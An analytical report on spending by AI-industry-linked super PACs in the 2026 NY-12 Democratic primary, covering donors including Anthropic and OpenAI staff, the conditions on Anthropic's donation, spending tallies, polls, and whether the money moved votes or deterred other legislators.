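Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, provided almost all of You Can Push Back's money. The group's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which runs to the end of May, attributes all but $1,500 of its $3.52 million in receipts to him. The group filed the report on 10 June, so voters could look up its main donor before the election.

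The group had made $1.9 million of independent expenditures by the end of April. It also spent just over $1 million on operating costs, including $350,000 for a field programme and $440,000 for two campaign consulting firms. Tallies of independent expenditures exclude these costs, so if much of that work was for Bores, the group spent more on supporting him than the usual figure of about $2 million.

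Besides supporting Bores, Larsen's group bought television advertisements for Manny Rutinel in Colorado's eighth district. A report it filed on 9 June shows that it had spent $949,259 on that race.

Some of You Can Push Back's activity may have been less open. Schlossberg complained on X that bots and fake accounts were working for Bores. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Politico then identified at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted in support of Bores, and found evidence suggesting a connection to the group. The group declined to comment to Politico.

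### Dream NYC

Dream NYC began with a $50,000 donation from Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. By the end of March, Ziegler had given $290,000 of the $402,510 the group had raised, and an employee of the trading firm Jane Street had given $100,000, Transformer reports. Ziegler's donations eventually reached $790,000. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, gave $200,000.

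The group spent about $2.48 million, all in support of Bores. It had spent only $581,549 by 4 June, so it too spent most of its money in the last three weeks.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that a government accountability group had raised concerns about Dream NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign and possible illegal coordination. Such ties justify questions but don't establish a violation.

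### Guardrails Alliance

The last group to join was Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC made up mainly of unions and technology workers. It promised $250,000 for Bores in the week before the vote. On 18 June it reported two purchases totalling $285,000, which Tech Influence Watch lists as estimates for producing and placing advertisements.

Guardrails' co-founder, Shaunna Thomas, told The New York Times that the group did not intend to match Leading the Future's spending or bring in "another set of billionaires". Guardrails could not have matched that spending anyway, as it had raised $741,778 by the end of June and hoped to raise $15 million over the whole election cycle.

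Seven OpenAI employees gave Guardrails more than $215,000, even though their company's president was a main funder of the network that Guardrails opposed. Fearn reported that Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 of this and another $200,000 to Dream NYC. Cerón Uribe told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held private companies accountable. Sneha Revanur, the founder of the advocacy group Encode, welcomed the donations as a sign that OpenAI's staff felt free to oppose their leaders openly.

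### Whether the advertisements discussed AI

Both large networks seem to have largely avoided AI in their advertising, as ArcaMax reported, but the filings can't confirm this for NY-12. In the week before the vote, Jobs and Democracy PAC bought television time, digital advertisements, newspaper space, digital billboards and a $3,330 billboard on a truck, but the reports do not describe the content of any of these.

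Public First Action mentioned AI in some of its own advertising. In New Jersey, it ran an issue advertising campaign that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked voters to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". But when the network's super PACs asked for votes, they apparently found other subjects more useful, as Think Big did.

Nguyen wrote that Bores had not planned to centre his campaign on AI safety and that the feuding super PACs had pushed that label onto him. If their advertisements seldom discussed AI, the label must have come largely from news coverage of the spending, and from Bores, who talked about it constantly.

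### Anthropic's part

Money connected to Anthropic came from the company, its chief executive and its other employees. Different rules governed each.

On 12 February Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action. It described the nonprofit's work as public education and support for AI safeguards, and said that "vast resources" had gone to organisations opposing such efforts. It mentioned no limit on using the money in elections. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the company would spend the money to back candidates. When Public First entered NY-12 a week later, Bellan's *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC* (2026) also linked the donation to the support for Bores.

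The condition on the donation became public in April. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the publication asked Anthropic whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, and a spokesperson replied that the company had restricted the money "from being used to influence federal elections". Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed the restriction in the two months since the donation was announced, although several news organisations had reported that the money would pay for political activity.

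By 30 June, a week after the primary, the company had given nothing beyond its original $20 million, a person familiar with the matter told Axios (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, for a total of $40 million. This time it stated the condition publicly and in broader terms, saying that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

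Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) noted that the group could use it for or against candidates.

According to Transformer, people who worked at Anthropic gave $3.15 million to Public First, $790,000 to Dream NYC and $100,000 directly to Jobs and Democracy PAC, including Amodei's donation. They also gave $263,000 to Bores's own campaign. Transformer cautions that such donations come from individuals and may not reflect their employer's views.

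These people gave about $4 million to the three super PACs. If all of it had paid for advertising in NY-12, it would have covered less than a quarter of what the four groups spent supporting Bores. The true share could be smaller, because Jobs and Democracy PAC also supported other candidates, or larger, because some of Public First Action's anonymous donors may work for Anthropic or have invested in it.

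Several headlines simplified where the money came from. One, Fortune's *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (2026), went on to credit Anthropic with spending $10 million to rescue him. Another, from Rogelberg (2026), was *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The filings list neither company as a donor to the super PACs that bought the advertising. Brockman and Amodei gave as individuals, and Anthropic's own money went to the affiliated nonprofit.

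### What the condition can guarantee

A nonprofit can keep restricted money separate and use it only for permitted purposes, such as polling or educational events. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Without that $20 million and Anthropic's donation, it had still raised about $40 million, far more than the $15.4 million it gave to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The group could therefore easily have kept its promise, although the fundraising total is its own figure and outsiders cannot check its accounts.

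The condition can't guarantee that Anthropic's donation had no effect on election spending. Suppose Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on public education. Once Anthropic paid for that work, the group could have moved the other donors' money to its super PACs, which would then have had $20 million more for advertisements, none of it from Anthropic. The donation would have freed much less if the group would otherwise have done little educational work, and only its leaders know how much it would have done.

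Tax law also links the two kinds of spending. Politics cannot be the primary activity of a 501(c)(4), and Transformer notes that people usually take this to mean political spending must stay below half of the total. Under that interpretation, a group that spends $20 million on education can spend almost $20 million on politics, and each extra dollar spent on education allows roughly another dollar of political spending, if someone else provides it.

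The line between education and political activity is also unclear. The Gottheimer advertisement praised a serving politician by name, but Transformer pointed out that it might not count as political activity under the tax rules because it did not tell viewers how to vote. Whether Anthropic's money could pay for a similar advertisement depends on how its agreement with the nonprofit defines influencing an election.

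Finally, the donation helped Public First before any of it was spent. Transformer argued that Anthropic's apparent backing made the group look like a credible rival to Leading the Future, may have attracted other donors, and gave politicians some confidence that they could support regulation safely. When the condition became public, Transformer wondered whether Public First was a "paper tiger". The group had disclosed only $3.48 million of election spending by then. Two months later, it had spent almost four times that amount on Bores alone.

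### The spending for and against him

The table covers advertising and other independent expenditures that AI-linked super PACs reported to the FEC. The 4 June figures come from Transformer. The final figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC come from Citation Needed, those for Dream NYC from Fearn, and those for Think Big from Nguyen. The final figures for the other two groups come from You Can Push Back's filing and Tech Influence Watch.

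| Super PAC | Position on Bores | By 4 June | Final | Main known source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $3.01 million | $13.2 million | Public First Action, whose donors are mostly undisclosed |
| Dream NYC | For | $0.58 million | $2.48 million | Individuals, including Anthropic and OpenAI employees |
| You Can Push Back | For | $1.90 million | $1.98 million | Chris Larsen |
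| Guardrails Alliance | For | – | $0.285 million | Unions and technology workers |
| **Total for** | | **$5.50 million** | **$17.9 million** | |
| Think Big | Against | $4.17 million | $8.15 million | Leading the Future |
| **Total** | | **$9.67 million** | **$26.1 million** | |

Published totals differ mainly because they count different groups. The lowest totals, about $13.1 million for Bores and $8.1 million against him, include only spending by Jobs and Democracy PAC and Think Big up to the primary. On 29 October Sledge reported that the two networks had spent $21.3 million on the race. Each network worked through one committee in NY-12, so this total is the sum of those two figures.

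The higher totals include the smaller groups. On 23 June, before the polls closed, Nguyen put the technology industry's spending at $27.83 million. She attributed $19.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, Dream NYC and You Can Push Back, and $8.15 million to Think Big. The remaining $280,000 or so matches Guardrails Alliance's spending. Rogelberg on 26 June and Fearn on 17 July both rounded the total to $27 million. Lower figures from the days before the vote, such as the $15 million in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public on 22 June, left out some of the groups or some of the late spending.

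In the table, spending by the three committees that Nguyen named adds up to about $17.7 million, not the $19.4 million she gave. She took her figure from Transformer, whose tracker shows $15.03 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC for Bores, almost $2 million more than other counts. That higher count accounts for nearly all of the difference.

An error in the committee's filings may be part of the explanation. Jobs and Democracy PAC's treasurer told the FEC in a *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026) that a vendor had fully refunded a digital advertising purchase. The committee amended its first report of the purchase to zero, but a later report still listed the original amount as an independent expenditure. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that its system replaces old filings with amended ones. That would not remove an error in a separate report.

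The letter covers spending only up to 3 June and does not give the size of the refund, so it can't explain the whole gap. The June records also contain many identical amounts. For example, Tech Influence Watch lists six digital purchases of $294,142 between 15 and 17 June, which could be separate orders or repeated entries. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because Citation Needed, Sledge and NOTUS all arrived at about $13 million. On that basis, AI-linked groups spent about $26 million, slightly less than the widely quoted $27 million.

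### Counterweight or rival industry money

Critics saw the spending on both sides as a business dispute. Molly White told NPR that the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and both were planning to go public in 2026. White's Citation Needed adds that critics have accused Anthropic of promoting policies that would help its business.

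Anthropic had denied this when it announced its first donation. It said effective regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should apply only to the developers of the most powerful models. The RAISE Act fits that description, as it applies to Anthropic as well as its competitors. But a rule can cost a company money and still help it if its rivals find compliance harder. Anthropic's July statement also called for action against "distillation attacks", in which others copy the abilities of a company's model without permission. Anthropic presented this as a national security issue, which it may well be, but such action would also protect the company's products.

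Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress opposed the RAISE Act, traced the whole conflict to Anthropic, telling Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to the company's growing involvement in AI legislation. Anthropic had tentatively supported an amended California bill in 2024 and later endorsed other bills. By his account, Public First could hardly claim to be restoring a balance that Anthropic, its best-known donor, had upset. This has some merit as an account of the lobbying, but supporting a bill is different from spending millions to defeat its sponsor, which Leading the Future did first.

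Public First's leaders presented their spending as protection for politicians. Carson said that "no elected official will stand alone" when backing AI safeguards. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 to the Public First super PAC. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract as much of the industry's political spending as he could, and that Leading the Future in particular had motivated him.

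The order of events supports the view that this spending was a response to Think Big's attack, but the amounts fit less well. By 4 June the groups supporting Bores had spent $1.3 million more than Think Big. Jobs and Democracy PAC then spent another $10 million, while Think Big spent $4 million. A group that wanted only to cancel out the attack could have stopped much earlier.

In their defence, the groups supporting Bores couldn't know how much more their opponents would spend. Leading the Future had promised $10 million and had far more available, and Bloomberg's $10 million was also helping Lasher. But by June the pro-Bores groups were trying to win the race as well as answer an attack.

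The donors' jobs also count against the theory that this was a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI researchers gave to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC, and a Google DeepMind engineer gave $250,000 to Public First. None of them had an obvious business reason to help Anthropic. Transformer linked several of the network's disclosed donors to effective altruism and the Bay Area's AI safety community, which suggests that they shared a belief about the dangers of AI. That makes their motives look less commercial, but their influence is still a problem because a few people who work in the industry gave more than almost any voter could, and a politician who relied on them would have reason to listen to them.

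No one can judge the motives of donors whose names are secret. Transformer, whose own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has ties to the same community, criticised Public First Action in April for keeping its donors secret. The nonprofit lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but it had already sent at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. Cohen said the practice "seems pretty standard", and Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with secret donors, but did not use it to fund its super PACs. Voters in NY-12 could trace most of Think Big's money to Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, but could trace most of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money only as far as Public First Action.

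## The result and whether the money moved votes

Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes out of 107,890 in the certified count. Together the two men took almost three quarters of the vote.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Three other candidates and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% |

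Bores would have won by 39,789 to 39,788 if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had switched to him, since each switch narrows the gap by two votes. Those 2,152 people were 2 percent of everyone who voted, or about one in twenty of Lasher's voters. Bores could also have won with 4,304 more votes from people who didn't vote for Lasher, for example from one in six of those who chose Schlossberg, Schwalbe or Conway.

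Anything that moved 2 percent of voters from one man to the other could therefore have decided the race. AI-linked groups spent about $240 on advertising for every ballot cast, so their money probably swayed some voters. But the two sides' advertisements pushed in opposite directions, and Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI.

### East Side and West Side

Lasher built his lead on the West Side. He finished 6,293 votes ahead of Bores in the 69th Assembly district, which he represented, and the neighbouring 67th. Bores led by 1,990 votes across the rest of NY-12, which includes his own 73rd district on the Upper East Side.

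In the 2022 primary, Nadler, from the West Side, beat Representative Carolyn Maloney, from the East Side, after redistricting put them in the same district. Maloney endorsed Bores in 2026, and by early March the race was becoming another contest between the two sides of Central Park, according to Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*.

Bores, who is from the East Side, needed to win heavily there to make up for the West Side, and he did not. Lasher carried many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to win. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district, including Kips Bay, Hudson Yards and Midtown.

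The advertisements against Bores don't easily explain Lasher's lead on the West Side, where Lasher was the local candidate and Nadler's chosen successor. They might explain more of the result on the Upper East Side. The returns there are consistent with the advertisements having turned some of Bores's own constituents against him, but also with those voters simply having trusted Nadler and the governor.

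### What else helped Lasher

Nadler endorsed Lasher on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US elections. This brought no immediate jump in the polls, and later that month one pollster had Lasher at 6 percent. According to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026), Nadler said at a memorial service on 11 March that he still expected Lasher to win. Bloomberg endorsed Lasher the next day and was ready to spend up to $5 million on the race. He eventually gave about $10 million to the super PAC supporting Lasher.

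Governor Hochul also backed Lasher, her former policy director, and stood beside him with Nadler at the victory party on the Upper West Side. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* named four winners that night: the West Side, Bloomberg, OpenAI and Lasher. Including OpenAI was imprecise, since the company had given no money to the super PAC that attacked Bores, although OpenAI's president had helped finance it.

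Endorsements can matter a lot in a primary because voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates. In NY-12 the leading candidates also hardly disagreed on policy, so a Democrat who had voted for Nadler since 1992 might reasonably have followed his endorsement. But an endorsement influences only people who hear about it. In March more than half of likely voters did not recognise Lasher's name or weren't sure about him, and Bloomberg's money paid for reaching them.

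Bloomberg's $10 million also made outside support for the two front-runners almost equal. Together with Think Big's $8 million, it brought the spending that helped Lasher against Bores to about $18 million. The groups supporting Bores spent nearly $18 million and Nuestro PAC spent $2 million against Lasher, for a total of about $20 million. Counting only the AI-linked groups, which spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, makes it look as if he wasted a large advantage.

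If outside money did defeat Bores, Bloomberg's may well have done more than Think Big's. It was the larger sum, and it promoted the one rival who could beat him, whereas an attack on Bores could have sent some of his supporters to Schlossberg, Schwalbe or Conway.

### What the polls showed

Pollsters published at least eleven surveys of the race, and several had sponsors with an interest in the result. City & State's *Heard Around Town* (2026) reported that Conway's campaign commissioned a GQR poll that put him second. GQR's memo, *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), emphasised that he was ahead of both Assembly members. Leading the Future paid Schoen Cooperman Research for a poll in which Bores had 11 percent. Dream NYC, one of the super PACs supporting Bores, sponsored a Public Policy Polling survey in which he narrowly led.

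Those three polls took place within nine days of one another, yet Bores's support ranged from 11 to 20 percent and Lasher's from 6 to 19. Random error is unlikely to explain differences that large. Sponsors tend to publish polls that suit them, and pollsters word their questions differently and reach different people.

Other sponsors had less obvious reasons to favour a candidate. The television station PIX11 paid for the Emerson College poll. *Polling Results* (Honan, 2026) is a memo to the Grand Penn Community Alliance, a group interested in rebuilding Penn Station. It covered both Penn Station and the primary. The Siena Research Institute polled only registered Democrats aged 50 or over for AARP, which represents older Americans. Hart Research polled twice and Tavern Research once.

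The table gives each candidate's percentage. A dash marks an unidentified sponsor.

| Dates (2026) | Pollster | Sponsor | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | – | 300 | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 | 33 |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 300 | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | Conway's campaign | 500 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
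| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | Dream NYC | 608 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| 9–13 March | Hart | – | 404 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 28 |
| 16–22 April | Honan | Grand Penn Community Alliance | 300 | 19 | 28 | 20 | 9 | 23 |
| 6–9 May | Hart | – | 400 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 28 |
| 11–15 May | Tavern | – | 910 | 20 | 16 | 17 | 9 | 28 |
| 12–14 May | GQR | – | 500 | 26 | 23 | 14 | 17 | 20, with other candidates |
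| 16–17 May | Emerson College | PIX11 | 425 | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 32 |
| 27 May–1 June | Siena | AARP | 416, aged 50 and over | 21 | 32 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| **23 June** | **Result** | | **107,890 votes** | **34.9** | **38.9** | **10.9** | **6.1** | |

Rogelberg wrote afterwards that Lasher had been expected to win, but the polls were mixed. Bores led three of the five conducted in May, though by margins well within the usual sampling error. Six days before the vote, Brown and colleagues called the primary "ultracompetitive". Annie McDonough, a City & State reporter, had argued that Bores was the front-runner, since his opponents were all attacking his financial backers.

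The polls also missed some late changes. Schwalbe had 4 percent in Hart's March poll and 2 percent in AARP's, but she finished with 7 percent, and no super PAC had spent heavily for her. Conway's campaign had spent $5.7 million by 3 June, nearly as much as the Bores, Lasher and Schlossberg campaigns combined, but he finished fifth. Many voters evidently decided in June, and not always for the candidate they had seen advertised most.

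### Most of the money came after the last poll

Think Big had spent about $2.4 million against Bores when Nguyen reported on the race in May. By 4 June, three days after AARP's interviews ended, the AI-linked groups on both sides had together spent a little under $10 million.

They spent about $16 million more between then and the vote, more than 60 percent of their final total. No public poll measured opinion during those weeks. The last one that included voters of all ages ended on 17 May, more than five weeks before the primary.

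Comparing AARP's poll with the result gives only a rough idea of what happened in June. Lasher led by 11 points among Democrats aged 50 and over in the poll and won by 4 points overall. Either younger voters preferred Bores, or some older voters moved to him in June. Bores's strength in the district's younger neighbourhoods suggests that younger voters' support for him explains at least part of the difference. If it explains all of it, the last $16 million had little net effect.

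### Persuasion against Bores

Leading the Future's advertisements could have turned people against Bores. But the attack could also have won him votes by making him better known and by annoying Democrats who dislike billionaires in politics, and it could have helped him indirectly because other groups spent money to defend him.

The polls contain some evidence that the attack advertisements reached people. In late February, when Think Big had spent about $1.5 million, 80 percent of likely voters had recently heard at least a little about Bores, according to Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026). Asked about the tone of what they had heard, 56 percent called it mostly negative and 9 percent mostly positive.

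Two weeks later, the poll figures were less negative for Bores. In Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), 20 percent of voters said the information they had received about him was mostly negative, 14 percent said it was mostly positive, and 53 percent had heard nothing. The groups supporting him had begun to advertise by then, which may have helped. But Hart asked about communications in "the past few weeks" and Public Policy Polling asked a looser question, so comparing the two polls does not reliably measure change. Neither pollster asked the same question about the other candidates.

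Favourability ratings allow a better comparison, because both pollsters asked about Bores and Lasher in the same way.

| Poll | Candidate | Favourable | Unfavourable | Did not know or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Policy Polling, February | Bores | 25% | 19% | 56% |
| Public Policy Polling, February | Lasher | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Hart, March | Bores | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| Hart, March | Lasher | 37% | 6% | 57% |

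In each poll, the same number of people liked Bores as liked Lasher. About 10 percent more of the voters had an opinion of Bores than of Lasher, and all of those extra voters disliked him. An attack that made Bores better known mainly by giving people reasons to dislike him would produce this pattern.

Some of the dislike of Bores might instead have come simply from his becoming better known. Schlossberg and Conway were better known than Bores and had higher unfavourable ratings in the two polls, though no AI super PAC attacked either of them. Each had his own problems, such as Conway's Republican past, but well-known candidates in this race generally had more critics.

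It is also uncertain how many votes the dislike lost him. With four strong candidates, most people were never going to vote for Bores, and an advertisement that made a Schlossberg supporter think worse of him did not lose him a vote. Despite his higher unfavorable ratings, Bores was still level with or ahead of Lasher in all five polls taken between early February and mid-March, when the attack advertising was already running.

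Experiments suggest that campaign advertising can work in a primary, although the effect may not last. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, a 2018 review of field experiments by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on how people voted in US general elections. It did find effects in primaries, where voters have no party label to guide them.

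In 2006, political scientists ran an experiment in Texas to test how long television advertisements affect voters. Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let them choose at random when and how heavily it would advertise in different parts of the state. Alan Gerber and colleagues reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that the advertisements had a strong effect on voters' preferences, but that it faded quickly.

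If the same was true in Manhattan, the January advertisement about immigration enforcement would have had little direct effect on the June vote, and advertising in the last few weeks would have mattered most. During those weeks the groups supporting Bores outspent Think Big by about three to one, so the late advertising may well have favoured him, though Bloomberg's money would have offset some of that advantage.

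### Backlash and publicity in his favour

Bores said in March that the attack ads were helping his name recognition, West Side Spirit reported. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the claim was plausible because he was one of several local politicians running against a Kennedy, and the ads gave journalists a reason to write about him.

Public Policy Polling's age breakdown offers some support. Among both voters under 46 and voters over 65, 58 percent said that what they had heard about Bores was mostly negative. But 40 percent of the younger group had a favourable opinion of him and 10 percent an unfavourable one, compared with 15 and 26 percent of the older group. Bores had the support of 31 percent of the younger voters and 10 percent of the older ones.

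The negative messages evidently did not stop many younger voters from liking him. Some may have liked him more because of who was attacking him. Others may have liked him anyway, because a 35-year-old computer scientist's campaign about technology appealed to his generation. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

Men and women differed in much the same way. In February Bores led Lasher by 29 to 18 percent among men and trailed by 13 to 21 among women, although men and women had heard similarly negative things. Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026) recorded nearly the same split in May, with men preferring Bores by 27 to 19 percent and women preferring Lasher by 24 to 15. Several million dollars of advertising between February and May had apparently done little to change who supported whom.

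Hart's poll was more encouraging for Bores among voters familiar with all four main candidates. In that group he had 38 percent, Lasher 24, Schlossberg 16 and Conway 10. These voters were the most likely to have followed the news about the attack, so the result fits the theory that publicity helped him. But only 43 percent of the sample knew enough about Lasher to rate him, so at most about 170 people could have been familiar with all four. Voters who know every candidate three months before a primary are also unusual. Many of the other voters preferred Lasher once they got to know him.

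### The support that the attack provoked

The spending in support of Bores is the easiest consequence of the attack to see, because the groups reported it, but it is harder to tell how much they would have spent anyway. Bores had sponsored one of the country's best-known AI safety bills, and people worried about AI were giving to his campaign before Leading the Future named him. Some of them would probably have paid for advertising even without the attack, but they would have had less reason to spend $18 million.

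Think Big's attack drew more than two dollars of support for Bores for each dollar the group spent. The attack therefore helped him if a dollar for him moved as many votes as a dollar against him, but that assumption is doubtful. Advertising usually becomes less effective as voters see more of it, and by June people in NY-12 were seeing a great deal. The support also had a political drawback, because it let Lasher present himself as the candidate without an AI company's backing.

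### Why the result cannot separate the effects

Bores lost by 4 points, but that margin reflects everything that happened in the race. Measuring the effect of the attack would require knowing how he would have done without it.

If he would have lost by 4 points anyway, then persuasion, backlash and the extra support cancelled out. If he would otherwise have lost by 15, the attack helped him by 11 points. If he would have won by 2, it reduced his margin by 6 points and lost him a seat in Congress. The certified count is consistent with all of these, and with any mixture of large and small effects that adds up to the same total.

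Comparing neighbourhoods wouldn't show whether the advertisements moved votes, because all of NY-12 is in the same television market and they ran throughout the district. Comparing households on Think Big's mailing list with other households wouldn't isolate the effect of its leaflets either. Campaigns choose whom to send mail to, usually people they think they can persuade, so the two groups would have differed from the start. A proper test would have required Think Big to leave some households off the list at random.

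Other elections don't show much about whether the money moved votes either. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group had opposed the RAISE Act, told Rogelberg that this was the only race so far in which both AI camps had fought over the same seat. In most races, he said, AI super PACs support incumbents, who nearly always win no matter who pays for their ads. A network's win-loss record therefore reveals little about its influence on voters.

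### Whether the attack lifted Bores from single digits

Supporters of AI regulation argued that the backlash against Leading the Future helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group became involved and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

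The known public polls can't confirm that Bores started in single digits. The earliest was taken on 4–9 February, almost three months after the network announced its campaign and two weeks after the immigration advertisement began. It had Bores at 9 percent, so he could easily have been in single digits in November, when he had been a candidate for only a month. Calvin may also have seen private polling. But no other known public poll had Bores in single digits, and another pollster had him at 20 percent before the end of February.

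Bores gained support between the winter and June. Lasher, whom Leading the Future left alone, gained about as much, which makes it harder to attribute Bores's rise to the attack. The best comparison uses pollsters who surveyed the race twice. Between GQR's two polls, Bores rose 15 points and Lasher rose 12. Between Hart's two polls, Bores rose 2 points and Lasher rose 6. Schlossberg lost support in both cases.

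These figures suggest that much of the rise came from voters deciding the contest was between the two Assembly members. Several minor candidates had withdrawn, and Schlossberg's early lead probably owed a lot to his family name. Bores and Lasher both gained support as voters learned about the alternatives to him.

Lasher is an imperfect comparison because he had Bloomberg's money and endorsements that Bores lacked. Bores might have needed the backlash, and the spending it brought him, just to keep up. Calvin's account is therefore possible. The publicity almost certainly helped Bores become one of the two leading candidates, but the available evidence does not show that he would have stayed in single digits without it.

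Calvin also pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and took this as a sign that the network knew it was not responsible. When Axios asked Vlasto about the result, he said only that the organisation would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". The lack of celebration is weak evidence, because another supporter of the RAISE Act had just won a safe seat, and the network may have seen no advantage in boasting to a future congressman about Bores's defeat.

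Kovacevich, by contrast, thought neither side got much for its money, because Leading the Future had failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat and Public First had failed to show that it could elect a "vocal AI regulation champion". He said he was not convinced that AI was a top priority for voters, although he thought it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

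Whether his judgement of Leading the Future is right depends on what the network wanted. It opposed Bores and never spent money against Lasher, so it got the result it had named in November, whether or not it was responsible. His judgement of Public First is harder to dispute, because that network spent about $13 million to elect Bores and he lost.

### How much voters cared about AI

Rogelberg cited a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor. AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. An NBC News poll in March found that 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Many Americans were therefore uneasy about AI but did not choose candidates on that basis.

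Both surveys covered the whole country. AARP (2026) asked the most detailed questions about issues in NY-12, and had older Democrats choose the issue that mattered most to their vote. Threats to democracy came first with 49 percent, followed by prices and the cost of living with 9 percent and jobs and the economy with 8 percent. AI was not on the list, so the poll can't show how many people would have chosen it, but threats to democracy led by so much that AI would almost certainly have been far behind.

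AI could have affected the vote despite its low ranking. All the leading candidates opposed President Trump, so voters who cared most about democracy needed some other reason to prefer one of them. Conway, whose whole campaign was about the threat from Trump, had only 13 percent in the same AARP poll. A lesser issue can decide a vote when the candidates agree on the main one, and AI needed to do so for only one voter in fifty to change the result.

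A low ranking for AI also doesn't show that the AI groups' advertising failed. Much of Think Big's advertising was about immigration enforcement and Bores's financial backers, and the groups supporting him also seem to have mostly avoided AI. A voter with no interest in AI could still have turned against Bores because of an advertisement about Palantir, or towards him because of an advertisement on another subject.

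The ranking and the record of Bores's opponent, Lasher, both weaken the idea that many Democrats voted for Bores as a protest against the AI industry. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children. A Democrat who cared about AI more than anything else could vote for Lasher and still expect a representative who wanted to regulate it.

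## Whether the campaign deterred other politicians

Lasher's victory gave Leading the Future the result it wanted in NY-12. But the network also aimed to influence politicians elsewhere, so a fair judgement of its campaign depends on what those politicians did next.

### What would count as evidence

Politicians deterred by the campaign would act differently. A legislator might withdraw an AI bill, or let it die in committee and stop mentioning it. A candidate might remove AI from her platform. A sponsor might keep the bill but cut the parts the industry disliked most, which would be a partial success for the network. These things often happen for other reasons, so any of them would be much stronger evidence if someone in the politician's office said that fear of a super PAC was the cause.

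The most effective deterrence would be hard to detect, because a legislator who decides against writing an AI bill has nothing to withdraw, and few politicians want to admit that a donor frightened them. Bill counts could also miss it. If 20 legislators each introduced an AI safety bill one year, 40 planned to do so the next, and the attack on Bores scared off 10 of them, the number of bills would still rise from 20 to 30.

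Politicians who talk to reporters about super PACs are mostly the ones who aren't afraid of them, so news coverage will contain more examples of defiance than of retreat, even if retreat is more common.

It is also early to judge the effect of Bores's defeat. Most state legislatures do the bulk of their work in the first half of the year, so the 2026 sessions took place after the network's threat but largely before he lost. If his defeat discourages legislators more than the threat did, the sessions that open in January 2027 will be the first to show the full effect.

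### The winner's position on AI

Lasher saw the attack more closely than almost any other politician, and he kept supporting AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, Axios reported, supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he said he would not take cues from the "two big AI companies" on protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment". Rogelberg wrote that Lasher then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as the man he had beaten.

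The network spent about $8 million, and the district still got a congressman who wants to regulate AI. But Lasher's continued support for regulation is weak evidence that the campaign failed to deter politicians. He had supported the RAISE Act before the network named its first target, and dropping that position could have lost him votes among Manhattan Democrats. He could also have relied on Bloomberg's money if the network had attacked him.

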